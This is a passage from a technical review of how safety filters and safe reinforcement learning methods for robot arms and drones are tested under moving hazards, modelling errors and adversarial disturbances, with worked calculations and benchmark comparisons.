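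The escapes mainly test how the filter handles an outdated hazard position. At 50 mm per second they take one, three and six seconds, and an episode can last 15 seconds or more. If the motion begins with the episode, the hazard then stays still in its new position for much of the run. Agarwal and Raghunathan also displaced the hazard in the static scenes and left the ellipsoid in its original place. With a displacement of 50 mm, the filter kept only 27.6 per cent of its original benefit, even though the hazard was not moving.

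In a further test on the 300 mm escape, the multi-link shield had collisions in 30.29 per cent of episodes when the ellipsoid's position was frozen at the start. With tracking updates every 1 to 20 steps, the rate was between 22.76 and 24.84 per cent. Giving the shield the hazard's true motion reduced it only to 21.47 per cent. An outdated position therefore explains about nine percentage points, and the other 21 have different causes. For example, the elbow and upper arm have no protection, and the shield's calculation leaves out the hazard's velocity. If the calculation finds no safe command, the arm carries out the policy's original one.

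OSCBF's high collision rates are weak evidence about the effect of motion, because its spheres do not reach the open fingertips. When Agarwal and Raghunathan enclosed the hazard in a larger sphere, OSCBF's collision rate on the 300 mm escape fell from 31.73 to 25.80 per cent, which is not significantly different from the multi-link shield's rate.

### Which still scenes to compare with

AEGIS's collision rate rises by more than six points when the obstacle moves, from 22.76 per cent in the stationary condition to 29.17 per cent in the 300 mm escape, which uses the same 13 scenes. Comparing the escape with the established benchmark of 32 static scenes would hide this increase, because AEGIS's collision rate on that larger set is 30.75 per cent.

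The orbit condition has a similar problem. A 25 mm circle isn't feasible in every scene, so Agarwal and Raghunathan use a separate set of 13, of which only nine also appear in the other conditions. AEGIS's collision rate was 15 points higher in orbit than in the stationary condition, but the four scenes that aren't shared may account for part of that. Reporting both conditions on the nine shared scenes would remove the effect of using different scenes.

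In the paper's headline result, the shield reduces collisions from 65.62 to 27.27 per cent, averaged over all six conditions, including the one with a stationary hazard. Across the five conditions with a moving hazard, collisions fall from 62.05 to 28.49 per cent. The shield still helps a great deal when the hazard moves, but its benefit is smaller.

### What a millimetre counts as

An episode counts as a collision if the hazard's displacements along the three axes add up to more than 1 mm at any step, so a nudge of 0.4 mm along each axis is enough. This low threshold matters little in the static runs, where the unfiltered arm displaced the hazard by a median of 147.7 mm and by more than 10 mm in over nine in ten episodes. Raising the threshold to 10 mm reduced the advantage of guarding the forearm and wrist as well as the gripper from 6.12 to 5.12 points.

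The 10 mm check covers only the static runs. For the moving runs, Agarwal and Raghunathan define a collision slightly differently, measuring the hazard's displacement from its latest commanded position instead of its initial one. The hazard travels 2.5 mm between control steps, so if it lagged half a step behind its command, the episode would count as a collision even if nothing had touched it. There is no evidence that this happened, but a 10 mm check on the moving runs would show whether it did.

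Agarwal and Raghunathan did record contacts between robot and hazard. Of the episodes that counted as collisions, 82 per cent included a contact without a filter, but only 48 per cent with the multi-link shield. In the rest, the arm may have pushed another object into the hazard. Counting only episodes with a contact leaves the ranking unchanged:

| Method | Episodes with contact, average of six conditions (%) |
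|---|---|
| No filter | 53.85 |
| OSCBF | 31.86 |
| AEGIS | 23.61 |
| Multi-link shield | 13.17 |

These are averages over all six conditions, so they support the ranking of the filters but not the comparison between still and moving hazards.

### Out of the way or into it

A second test with the same policy and the same four task suites produced a very different picture. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, added a third level to SafeLIBERO in which the hazard moves "adversarially". It follows a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stops. Their frozen filter imitates AEGIS but receives the hazard's exact initial position from the simulator. Their own filter, KNOWS, updates the position of every object at each step. It uses the policy's internal attention to work out which object the arm is reaching for, and treats all the others as obstacles. Averaged over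 the four suites, the collision rates were:

| Method | Still, near the target (%) | Still, in the path (%) | Moving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87.6 | 77.0 | 76.3 |
| Frozen filter | 17.8 | 23.9 | 70.8 |
| KNOWS | 23.6 | 31.3 | 26.9 |

The frozen filter is slightly better than KNOWS with still hazards and almost useless with moving ones. AEGIS kept more of its benefit in Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests. The direction of motion is the most plausible explanation for the difference, because a hazard that moves into the arm's path creates danger in places the frozen filter treats as safe. But the studies also define a collision differently. Park and colleagues count any contact with an object other than the target, whereas Agarwal and Raghunathan count displacement of the hazard.

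*Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) also uses obstacle paths that deliberately cross the arm's normal motion. This is a better test than moving obstacles in random directions, because many of those obstacles will move out of the arm's path, and averaging over all of them can make a dangerous kind of motion look harmless.

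Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested their shield on a small real arm while a person carried the hazard across the arm's path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the shield and in 11 of 16 without it. The difference is large, but the person couldn't move the hazard in exactly the same way each time, and the researchers did no matching runs with a still hazard.

### Was the motion new to the policy?

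Neither Agarwal and Raghunathan nor Hu and colleagues report training with moving hazards. π0.5 was also trained on data outside LIBERO, which may include some moving objects, but nothing suggests that it was trained to avoid them. In LIBERO, even a still hazard in the arm's path was unusual, so the stationary condition is already a shift in how episodes start. The moving conditions add a shift in the transition rule, and their results combine the effect of motion with the effect of its novelty.

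Separating the two takes a second policy that has trained with moving hazards. Let C be the collision rate, with the training condition named first and the test condition second. Then:

$$\underbrace{C(\text{still},\text{moving}) - C(\text{still},\text{still})}_{\text{total increase}} = \underbrace{C(\text{moving},\text{moving}) - C(\text{still},\text{still})}_{\text{motion}} + \underbrace{C(\text{still},\text{moving}) - C(\text{moving},\text{moving})}_{\text{novelty}}$$

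Suppose a policy trained with still hazards hits 5 per cent of them in a still test and 30 per cent in a moving test. A second policy, trained for just as long with moving hazards, hits 12 per cent in the moving test. Of the 25-point rise in the first policy's hit rate, 7 points come from the motion itself and 18 from not having trained with moving hazards. More varied training would then help far more than a faster tracker. If the second policy hit 28 per cent, only 2 points would come from the difference in training, and the designer would do better to look at sensors and brakes.

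For π0.5, novelty may explain little because the policy seems to ignore hazards altogether. Hu and colleagues describe it as "blindly" carrying out its planned actions. A policy that doesn't react to a still carton won't react differently when the carton starts to slide. AEGIS has no training on hazards, and the assumption that they stay still is built into its design.

The filter can itself cause distribution shift, because it changes the actions the arm executes. Hu and colleagues saw it push the arm to heights that were rare in the policy's training data, after which the policy sometimes failed to finish the task. In one example from *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, directly changing the action prevented a collision but left the arm in an unfamiliar state, and it ran out of time. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's static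 scenes, turning on a multi-link filter raised the share of episodes that avoided the hazard but failed the task from 1.50 to 21.94 per cent. A drop in success among moving hazards therefore needs to be measured against the same filter's success among still ones.

### Training among rotating gates

Tests that use motion the agent met in training are easier to find in reinforcement learning. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained and tested their agents in the same four moving environments. In one, obstacles circle on the agent's route. In the other three, one or two rotating walls surround the goal, each with a small opening. They paired each environment with two kinds of agent, one with two driven wheels and one that can accelerate in any direction, for a total of eight dynamic benchmarks, and also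 used five static ones.

Their method improves on the older model predictive shielding (MPS). Like Cinun and Hu's filter, MPS simulates whether the agent could still come to a safe stop after its proposed action. If it could, the resulting state is recoverable. If not, a simple backup policy, such as braking, takes over. This keeps the agent safe, but it may brake repeatedly in front of a rotating wall and never get through.

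Dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS) replaces the automatic braking with a short search:

1. The shield simulates the policy's proposed action. If the resulting state is recoverable, the agent carries out the action.
2. If not, a planner tries out sequences of actions over the next n steps, here five, and discards any sequence with an unrecoverable state.
3. Among the rest, it looks for the sequence with the highest value of

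$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_i + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

4. The agent carries out the first action of that sequence and starts again. If the planner finds no safe sequence, the agent brakes.

Here r is the reward at each step, γ discounts later rewards, and Q is the policy's estimate of the reward after the search ends. With a two-step search (n = 2), γ = 0.9 and a reward of −0.1 per step, braking leads to a state with Q = 5 and scores −0.1 − 0.09 + 0.81 × 5 = 3.86. Sliding along the wall towards the opening leads to Q = 8 and scores 6.29. Driving straight ahead leads to Q = 10 and would score 7.91, but it passes through an unrecoverable state, so the planner discards it and the agent slides along the wall.

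The policy also learns from these detours, and it receives a large penalty whenever it triggers the shield. It should therefore need the shield less often as training goes on. Averaged over the eight dynamic benchmarks, the results after training were:

| Method | Shield calls per episode | Violations per episode | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPS | 21.3 | none, by design | 11.9 |
| MPS | 90.4 | none, by design | 7.3 |
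| CPO | no shield | 4.0 | negative in all eight |
| PPO-Lagrangian | no shield | 7.0 | negative in all eight |
| TD3 with a penalty | no shield | 0.7 | negative in all eight |

The first two averages come from the results that Banerjee and colleagues list for each benchmark. In their text, they report averages of 24.7 and 124.1 calls, but only the listed results match their claim of 76 per cent fewer calls. TD3, an ordinary learning algorithm, was almost safe without a shield. Banerjee and colleagues explain that the unshielded agents learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

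In the five static benchmarks, neither DMPS nor MPS ever called its shield. But these benchmarks are also different tasks from the moving ones, so motion may not explain the whole difference. One involves driving a weak car up a hill, and two involve keeping to a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian had its worst safety record, 22.2 violations per episode, on the hill task, which has no moving obstacles. A matched control would train a new agent in the same scene with the walls stopped and the openings left in place.

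The motion is also unusually easy to predict because the obstacles repeat the same movements, the agent observes how far each has turned, and the shield has an exact model of the environment. The benchmarks therefore test timing more than prediction. When the shield was active, the planner took an average of 0.4 seconds per step, during which a real gate would keep turning but a simulation can be paused.

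### Two training grounds and a third map

Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) came closer to separating the effect of motion from that of novelty in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated wheeled robot drove to random targets without a map, using 21 laser readings. It trained either among fixed obstacles or among obstacles that moved to random positions at constant speed. They then tested the trained policies in a third environment not used in training.

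The CROP method turns the robot's collisions into rules. After each collision, it records the situation just before and the action that caused it. It merges similar records, estimates how often the policy would break the resulting rules, and subtracts that estimate from the reward. The comparison includes a policy with handwritten rules, one with a simple collision penalty, and PPO-Lagrangian.

Marzari and colleagues set PPO-Lagrangian's cost limit to the average cost of the penalty-based methods, which was 5 with fixed obstacles and 12 with moving ones. The penalty-based methods therefore had more than twice as many collisions when the obstacles moved. Each policy trained under the conditions in which its cost was measured, so distribution shift can't explain the difference. Shape might explain some of it, since the fixed obstacles are boxes and the moving ones are cylinders.

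Another check calculates how often policies from both training environments would break five simple rules, such as not driving forward when something is directly ahead. With all four methods, the policies trained with moving obstacles would break the rules slightly less often. The differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but there is no sign that training with moving obstacles made the robot worse at these basic decisions.

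In the third environment, CROP had an average cost of 1.8 and the policy with handwritten rules had 84.9, although their success scores were close, at 8.8 and 8.2. Collisions don't end an episode, so a robot that gets stuck against an obstacle can accumulate a very high cost. Marzari and colleagues give only one result per method, and don't specify which training ground the policies came from or whether the test obstacles moved. A full design would test both groups of policies on the familiar layout and a new one, each with still and with moving obstacles, and use the same obstacle shape throughout.

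If the agent learns during the test, exploration can also cause collisions. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) trained a classifier in one small grid to recognise states from which an obstacle could hit the agent within two steps. Agents then learned their tasks in three larger grids, and a cautious fallback policy took over whenever the classifier detected danger. One obstacle moved up and down in every grid. A collision could come from a random action, from the obstacle's motion, or from a classifier that worked less well in the new grid. Repeating the same learning process with the obstacle still would be the first step in separating these causes.

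### Changing one property of the motion

"Moving" covers many kinds of behaviour, and a tester can learn more by changing one property at a time:

- **Speed.** The hazard follows the same path at, say, 50, 100 and 200 mm per second. A faster hazard also spends less time in the robot's way on each crossing, so it should cross repeatedly and occupy the path for the same total time. Agarwal and Raghunathan use one speed throughout.
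- **Predictability.** The speed and the region stay the same, but the hazard turns around at random points instead of fixed ones. Banerjee and colleagues' gates are at one extreme and Marzari and colleagues' wandering cylinders are near the other.
- **Visibility.** A screen hides the hazard from the camera for a set time while its path stays the same. Agarwal and Raghunathan record at every step which cameras can see the hazard, so a similar analysis may be possible with the existing runs.
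- **Reaction to the robot.** A person may step back from an arm, whereas GUARD's ghosts move towards the robot. The hazard in Park and colleagues' test does neither, despite the word "adversarially", because it follows a fixed line. To isolate reaction, the tester can record the path of a hazard that responds to the robot and replay it as a fixed script in a second run.

A stopping-distance calculation shows how these properties combine. Suppose an arm moves at speed v and a hazard comes straight towards it at speed u. The arm needs a time τ to notice and respond, and then brakes at a constant rate a. To stop before contact, it needs a gap of

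$$d = \underbrace{v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}}_{\text{arm's travel}} + \underbrace{u\left(\tau + \frac{v}{a}\right)}_{\text{hazard's travel}}$$

Let the arm move at 200 mm per second and slow down by 1,000 mm per second each second, so that it stops in 0.2 seconds. With a position update every five control steps, it may wait 0.25 seconds for the update and another 0.05 for the next command, so τ = 0.30. Setting u to zero gives the gap for a still hazard that the arm notices equally late:

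| Hazard | u (mm/s) | τ (s) | Arm's travel (mm) | Hazard's travel (mm) | Gap needed (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 0 | 0.30 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Slow | 50 | 0.30 | 80 | 25 | 105 |
| Slow, hidden for one more second | 50 | 1.30 | 280 | 75 | 355 |
| Fast | 500 | 0.30 | 80 | 250 | 330 |
| Fast, with an update at every step | 500 | 0.10 | 40 | 150 | 190 |

At the benchmark's speed of 50 mm per second, motion adds only 25 mm to the gap, while hiding the hazard behind a screen for one second adds another 250 mm. For the fast hazard, updating the position at every step reduces the gap by 140 mm.

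The hazard's slow movement may explain why the tracking interval mattered so little in the 300 mm escape. The hazard moves 12.5 mm between updates five steps apart and 50 mm between updates 20 steps apart, while the tracker's own error was already about 50 mm. Collisions rose clearly only at 40 steps, when the hazard could move 100 mm between updates. A hazard moving at 500 mm per second would cover 125 mm in five steps, so an interval that works in this benchmark could be far too long near a person's hand.

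Stopping in time also keeps an arm from hitting a wall, but a moving hazard may still hit the arm after it stops. Both a contact count and a displacement count would record this as a collision, so a tester should log the arm's speed at contact. If the arm had already stopped, better brakes won't help, and it needs a way to move aside.

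## safe-control-gym: adding disturbances of known size

A hazard that a person carries across a robot arm's path moves a little differently each time. In a simulator, an experimenter can repeat a disturbance exactly, or double it without changing anything else. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, a suite of simulated tasks that allows this. While writing the review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), their group at the University of Toronto had found that no existing simulator offered constraints and disturbances for both conventional controllers and reinforcement learning.

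The suite has a cart-pole and a quadrotor. The cart-pole is a cart on a track with a hinged pole that must stay upright. The quadrotor is a drone with four rotors that moves either only up and down (1D) or in a vertical plane (2D). The controller has to hold a position or follow a path, and at every step the suite reports whether the controller has broken a constraint, such as a height limit.

### Where each disturbance enters

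An experimenter can disturb these tasks at five points. Let x be the robot's state, y what the controller measures and u its command. Four of the five points then appear in these equations:

$$x_{t+1} = f_{\xi}\big(x_t,\; u_t + d^{u}_t,\; w_t\big), \qquad y_t = x_t + d^{y}_t, \qquad u_t = \pi(y_t)$$

Here f is the physics of the robot, and the fifth point is the starting state $x_0$. The last column names the factor from Wibowo and colleagues' list that changes if training did not include the disturbance:

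| Symbol | What the experimenter alters | Example | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | Starting state | The pole starts at a steeper angle | $p(s)$ |
| $d^y$ | Measurement | The height sensor reads 5 cm too high | $p(o \mid s)$ |
| $d^u$ | Command | A motor delivers too much thrust | $p(a \mid s,o)$ |
| $\xi$ | Mass, pole length or inertia | The drone carries a camera | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ |
| $w$ | Outside force | Wind | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ |

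safe-control-gym can add three kinds of disturbance to the command and the measurement. White noise is a new random value at every time step, a step disturbance starts at some moment and stays, and an impulse is a single brief disturbance. A configuration file stores the settings, so another laboratory can run the same test.

Some work uses one symbol for every disturbance, as *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) does. That is convenient for a guarantee that should hold whatever the cause, but a tester who wants to know what to repair needs the separate symbols. Sometimes even these don't help. The vertical acceleration of the 1D drone, with thrust T and mass m, is

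$$\ddot z = \frac{T + d^u + w}{m} - g$$

so a motor with 0.02 newtons of excess thrust and an updraught of 0.02 newtons produce the same motion. In the vertical plane they differ. Thrust acts at right angles to the drone's body, so on a level drone extra thrust pushes only upwards and uneven thrust has to tilt the drone first, whereas wind can push it sideways immediately.

### Three kinds of controller in 2021

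Yuan and colleagues used the suite to compare three families of controller. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a conventional method that calculates commands from a simplified, linear model of the physics. GP-MPC combines planning with learning. It simulates command sequences with a model, carries out the first command of the best sequence, and plans again. It uses data to correct the model through a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. PPO and SAC are reinforcement learning methods that use no model.

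All the controllers could balance the pole and fly the 2D drone round a circle with a one-metre radius. GP-MPC started with a model that overestimated the physical parameters by 150 per cent, but on the cart-pole it nearly matched an LQR that had the correct parameters. On the drone, LQR strayed from the circle because its linear model fits fast manoeuvres badly, and PPO and SAC oscillated slowly around the path.

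The largest differences were in the data required. PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to perform as well as GP-MPC did before any training, and GP-MPC reached its best performance with at most a tenth of their data. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that much of this advantage comes from the model GP-MPC was given. Pre-training PPO in a simulation of the same inaccurate model would have given both methods the same prior information.

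The violation results followed a similar pattern. On the cart-pole, GP-MPC and a learned control barrier function needed far less data than PPO with a safety layer to reduce the time spent in violation. After training, these three methods were about equally safe, and plain PPO remained worse than GP-MPC and the barrier function. Yuan and colleagues also gave the drone a path that left its permitted area, so no controller could both follow it and stay safe. GP-MPC gave up some accuracy to respect the limits, while PPO with a safety layer struggled to balance accuracy and safety. The results depend on how well each method was tuned, and Yuan and colleagues present them mainly to show what the suite can compare.

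### A wrong mass and a familiar gust

Suppose a drone weighs 30 grams throughout training and 33 grams in the test. The 0.294 newtons of thrust that kept it hovering in training now lets it accelerate downwards at 0.89 metres per second squared. This is a distribution shift even though the mass stays constant during the test episode, because the transition rule differs from the one in training.

Like the warehouse carts, gusts can vary during a test and still follow the same rule as in training. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two drone controllers, one trained in still air and the other with random forces drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1 newtons. If a test draws its gusts the same way, they are a distribution shift for the first controller and an ordinary disturbance for the second.

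Multiplying every gust in the test by 1.5 makes the forces range from −0.15 to 0.15 newtons. A third of them are then stronger than any in the second controller's training, so the test is a distribution shift for it too. A steady wind of 0.08 newtons would also be a shift, even though 0.08 is within the training range, because training never consisted of only that force.

A changed mass can also fall within the training distribution, if each training episode used a new mass drawn from the same range as the test. Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with PPO trained on many pole lengths, and the version trained on many lengths coped better when the length changed.

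RAP, which trains against learned disturbances of the command, handled noise on the command well but a changed pole less well. Changing the pole affected LQR and GP-MPC less than it affected PPO. The effect of noise on LQR and GP-MPC is less clear, because Yuan and colleagues write that both are "no less resilient" than PPO or RAP but then give a reason why noise should hurt GP-MPC. They may have meant "no more resilient".

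### Gates, obstacles and an unknown weight

According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the suite may suit research on moving from simulation to real robots better than Safety Gym or AI Safety Gridworlds, because it can imitate so many real imperfections. Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*, report on a contest that used it for this purpose in 2022. A small drone had to fly through a series of gates to a target. A run counted as successful only if it had no collisions and no constraint violations. The levels were:

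| Level | Mass and inertia | Gates and obstacles | New values for each episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Known | Known | No |
| 1 | Altered | Known | No |
| 2 | Altered | Moved | No |
| 3 | Altered | Moved | Yes |
| Real flight | Real drone | Moved | No |

Each of the first three steps up in level adds one difficulty. Testing an unchanged controller on all four simulated levels would isolate the effect of each, but teams could adjust their controllers for each level. The third-placed team, from the University of Science and Technology of China, halved its maximum speed setting between level 0 and level 3. Its flight time rose from about 9.7 seconds on the two easiest levels to between 11.6 and 12.5 seconds on the next two, and the slower settings must account for part of that increase. In real flight, the team took 15.9 seconds.

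This team's handling of the unknown weight shows a practical difference between a constant error and a gust. A drone that is heavier than expected flies persistently too low, and a neural network could usually estimate the extra mass from the recorded height within two or three seconds. The controller then requested more upward acceleration:

$$a^{*} = a + \frac{\Delta m}{m}\,g$$

For the 33-gram drone, a correction of a tenth of g raises the thrust to exactly what the drone needs to hover. Nobody can correct for the next random gust this way, because it can't be predicted from earlier gusts.

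The second-placed team, Ekuflie, ran its controller 100 times on level 3. The drone collided in 2 per cent of the runs and violated constraints in 4 per cent, mostly because its random starting position was too close to the edge of the arena. With so few runs, the true collision rate could be from about 0.2 to 7 per cent.

### Raising one disturbance in steps

A single test at a single strength can't show how much disturbance a policy tolerates. For that, the tester needs a sweep. Take a drone policy that trained with gusts of up to 0.10 newtons:

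1. Freeze the policy, and choose a limit in advance, for example violations in at most 5 per cent of episodes.
2. Prepare 500 episodes, each with a fixed starting position and a fixed series of random numbers between −1 and 1.
3. Multiply every series by the largest force for the first level, run the 500 episodes, and count those with a violation. Repeat this for each level.
4. Plot the violation rate against the largest force, and find where the curve crosses the limit.

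Because every level uses the same starts and the same random numbers, only the size of the gusts changes. The results might be:

| Largest gust (newtons) | Episodes with a violation | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 0.10 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 0.15 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 0.20 | 36 | 7.2 |
| 0.25 | 105 | 21.0 |

Linear interpolation between the fourth and fifth rows gives a rate of 5 per cent at 0.175 newtons. This is only an estimate, because a measured rate of 7.2 per cent over 500 episodes is compatible with a true rate between about 5 and 9.5 per cent. The tester should add disturbance levels near 0.175 newtons and run more episodes there.

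The policy trained with a disturbance of 0.10 newtons, so that row is the baseline for measuring the effect of the shift. Still air is the calmest test, but it also differs from training. At 0.20 newtons, the shift adds 6.0 percentage points, and the other 1.2 would have occurred without it.

In this example, there is no sharp change at 0.10, where the shift to stronger gusts begins. Real policies can behave this way too. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) applied pushes of different sizes and directions to a simulated robot, and its learned policy recovered fully from pushes far stronger than those in training. The study measured landing speed and distance from the goal, not violations. Varying the direction of the pushes is still worth copying, because a policy may withstand a push from the front and fail when the same push comes from the side.

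*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) varies the error in the mass and inertia of a robot's links, with 100 simulations per error level, all from the same starting position. The paper uses a few representative levels, picked by hand partly to keep the graph readable. These levels show how failures increase, but they are too far apart to locate a crossing precisely. Even a level with no failures in 100 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

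The size of a disturbance also needs a unit. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) tests its policies with five kinds of disturbance, applied only after training, and fixes the random seed so that others can repeat the tests. In one of its two simulators it can't apply a sustained force directly, so it adds a vector of the same magnitude to the robot's velocity at every step. But a force changes velocity by an amount that depends on the robot's mass and the length of the time step. Unless the code converts the force to a velocity change using both, the same number produces a different disturbance in each simulator.

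### Random pushes and chosen pushes

Unlike the gusts in the sweep, an adversarial disturbance depends on what the drone is doing. It comes from a second policy, the adversary, which observes the robot and learns to choose the most harmful push within a fixed limit.

A simple system from Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, shows how much this matters. An object must stay within 2 metres of the origin. Its controller can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second each second, and the disturbance can add or subtract up to 0.5. Suppose the object is moving outwards at 1 metre per second and brakes as hard as it can:

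| Disturbance | Effective braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.50 m |
| Random, new value 200 times a second | 1.0 on average | 0.50 m, typically within 1 or 2 cm |
| Adversarial | 0.5 throughout | 1.00 m |

The random and adversarial pushes have the same maximum strength, but the random ones nearly cancel out, while the adversary always pushes against the brakes. If braking starts at 1.2 metres, the object stops at about 1.7 metres with random pushes. With the adversary, it would not stop until 2.2 metres, so it leaves the permitted area.

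Li and colleagues calculate which states are safe against the worst disturbance with a value that satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{h(x),\; \max_u \min_a V(x')\Big\}$$

where h is the current safety margin, u the command, a the disturbance and x′ the next state. V is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller makes the best choices and the adversary the worst ones. A state with a negative V may be perfectly safe in random wind.

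They then trained SAC-RIS on the suite's 2D drone, which had to follow a circle while staying between 0.5 and 1.5 metres high. The adversary could disturb the motor commands by up to half their maximum. SAC-RIS finished training with no violations, while two other safe algorithms, SAC-Lagrangian and RAC, violated the height limits substantially. However, all three faced the adversary that SAC-RIS had trained with, which was new to the other two, so the comparison combines the strength of the disturbance with a distribution shift. SAC-RIS also had considerable violations during training, and Li and colleagues recommend training it only in a simulator.

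Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this unfairness by giving the competing CMDP methods adversaries during training too. They added pushes to the robot's torso in three standard walking and balancing tasks and in eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the latter, a robot earns reward for speed and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. The adversary sees the robot's action before choosing its push, and it can make the robot fall as well as drive it over the limit. Their own method, JointSAC, learns a single value for reward and safety together. The table gives the average cost per episode in four of the tasks, over five training runs with 300 test episodes each:

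| Robot | Largest push (simulator units) | JointSAC | Safety filter | PCPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.38 | 17.06 |
| Half-cheetah | 20 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 152.87 | 0.15 |
| Walker | 25 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 1.56 | 0.76 |
| Ant | 2.5 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

JointSAC's cost never exceeded 0.03 in any of the 11 tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost is very high, but nearly all of it must come from one policy with a cost of roughly 760 per episode, because the standard deviation of 341 is almost the largest possible for five runs with that mean.

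Rao and colleagues chose the largest push for each robot by trial and error, and anything stronger caused many violations with every method. Their results therefore cover only one level of disturbance, close to where JointSAC would also fail. Testing a range of push strengths would show whether the other methods start to fail at slightly weaker pushes or at much weaker ones.

Their walking tests also don't include random pushes of matching size, so they can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the adversary's choices and how much from the size of its pushes. A tester could record the adversary's pushes, shuffle their order, and apply them to the same frozen policy. The shuffled pushes have the same sizes and directions but no longer depend on what the robot is doing. If violations fall from 30 per cent of episodes to 4 per cent, and the rate without pushes is 1 per cent, then timing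 accounts for 26 of the 29 percentage points added by the adversary's pushes.

### From the worst case to ordinary conditions

If a policy has no violations under the worst possible disturbance of a given size, it has none under random disturbances within the same limit, provided the starting states and everything else stay the same. But a learned adversary may not have found the worst disturbance. Write R for the violation rate of a fixed policy. Then:

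$$R(\text{random}) \le R(\text{worst}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(\text{learned adversary}) \le R(\text{worst})$$

Neither inequality implies that the learned adversary is more damaging than random pushes. A poorly trained adversary might push in the same direction every time and miss a weakness that random pushes would expose. Testing with both is sensible, as is training a new adversary against the finished policy.

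*MADR* (2025) illustrates how much safety can vary between methods designed for the worst case. In simulated worst-case wind, its drone avoided a pillar in 98.9 per cent of 100,000 runs, compared with 86.6 per cent for ISAACS, the framework on which JointSAC is based.

A failure against an adversary is even harder to translate into ordinary conditions, because it proves that a harmful sequence of pushes exists but not how often wind would produce it. To cause the same failure in the braking example, a random force would have to oppose the brakes almost continuously for a second or more, through hundreds of independent draws. But a real gust can blow in one direction for several seconds, so a test with white noise may underestimate the danger. Wind recorded where the drone will fly gives the best estimate for ordinary days.

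Designing for the worst case can also reduce performance when disturbances are weak. In *From Space to Time* (2025), a drone controller that assumed the strongest wind everywhere often never left its initial safe region. It would still do well in a test that counted only safety violations. Li and colleagues checked for this loss of performance by also testing their drone without disturbances, and SAC-RIS earned about as much reward as the two other algorithms.

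## A real robot: testing the safety critic apart from learning

Unlike a simulated drone, a real robot arm that learns by trial and error can damage hardware, for example by bending a connector or scratching a circuit board. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a Franka Research 3 arm to pick up a USB connector and push it into a slot on a motherboard. The arm commits a violation when it enters a keep-out region on the board or applies excessive contact force. They also used two simulated tasks, in which the arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three or carries a square nut to a peg.

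The arm learns under a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) introduced an early critic of this kind, SQRL. *Recovery RL* (2020) describes a critic with a recovery policy, which takes over when the predicted risk is high. SEVI's critic also estimates how much evidence supports its prediction.

### When the recovery policy takes over

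The critic learns to predict this target:

$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Here c is 1 if the current step is a violation and 0 otherwise, Q is the critic's estimate for the next step, and γ is 0.99. An action certain to cause a violation ten steps later has a risk of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so the critic can react well before any damage.

For each proposed action, the network outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β, which give:

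$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

The ratio β/(α − 1) is the noise that the network expects in its training targets, and ν works like a count of similar examples. The second formula thus resembles the variance of an average, which shrinks as the sample grows. On the USB task, the recovery policy takes over if the risk is at least 0.65 or the uncertainty is at least 0.45. For example:

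| Proposed action | m | Risk | β/(α − 1) | ν | Uncertainty | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and familiar | −1 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | Task policy |
| Apparently safe, unfamiliar | −1 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | Recovery policy |
| Dangerous and familiar | 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | Recovery policy |

Shithil and Liu set both thresholds before learning began, using 50 successful and 50 failed rollouts (recorded runs). They trained the recovery policy on 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm away from a near-failure.

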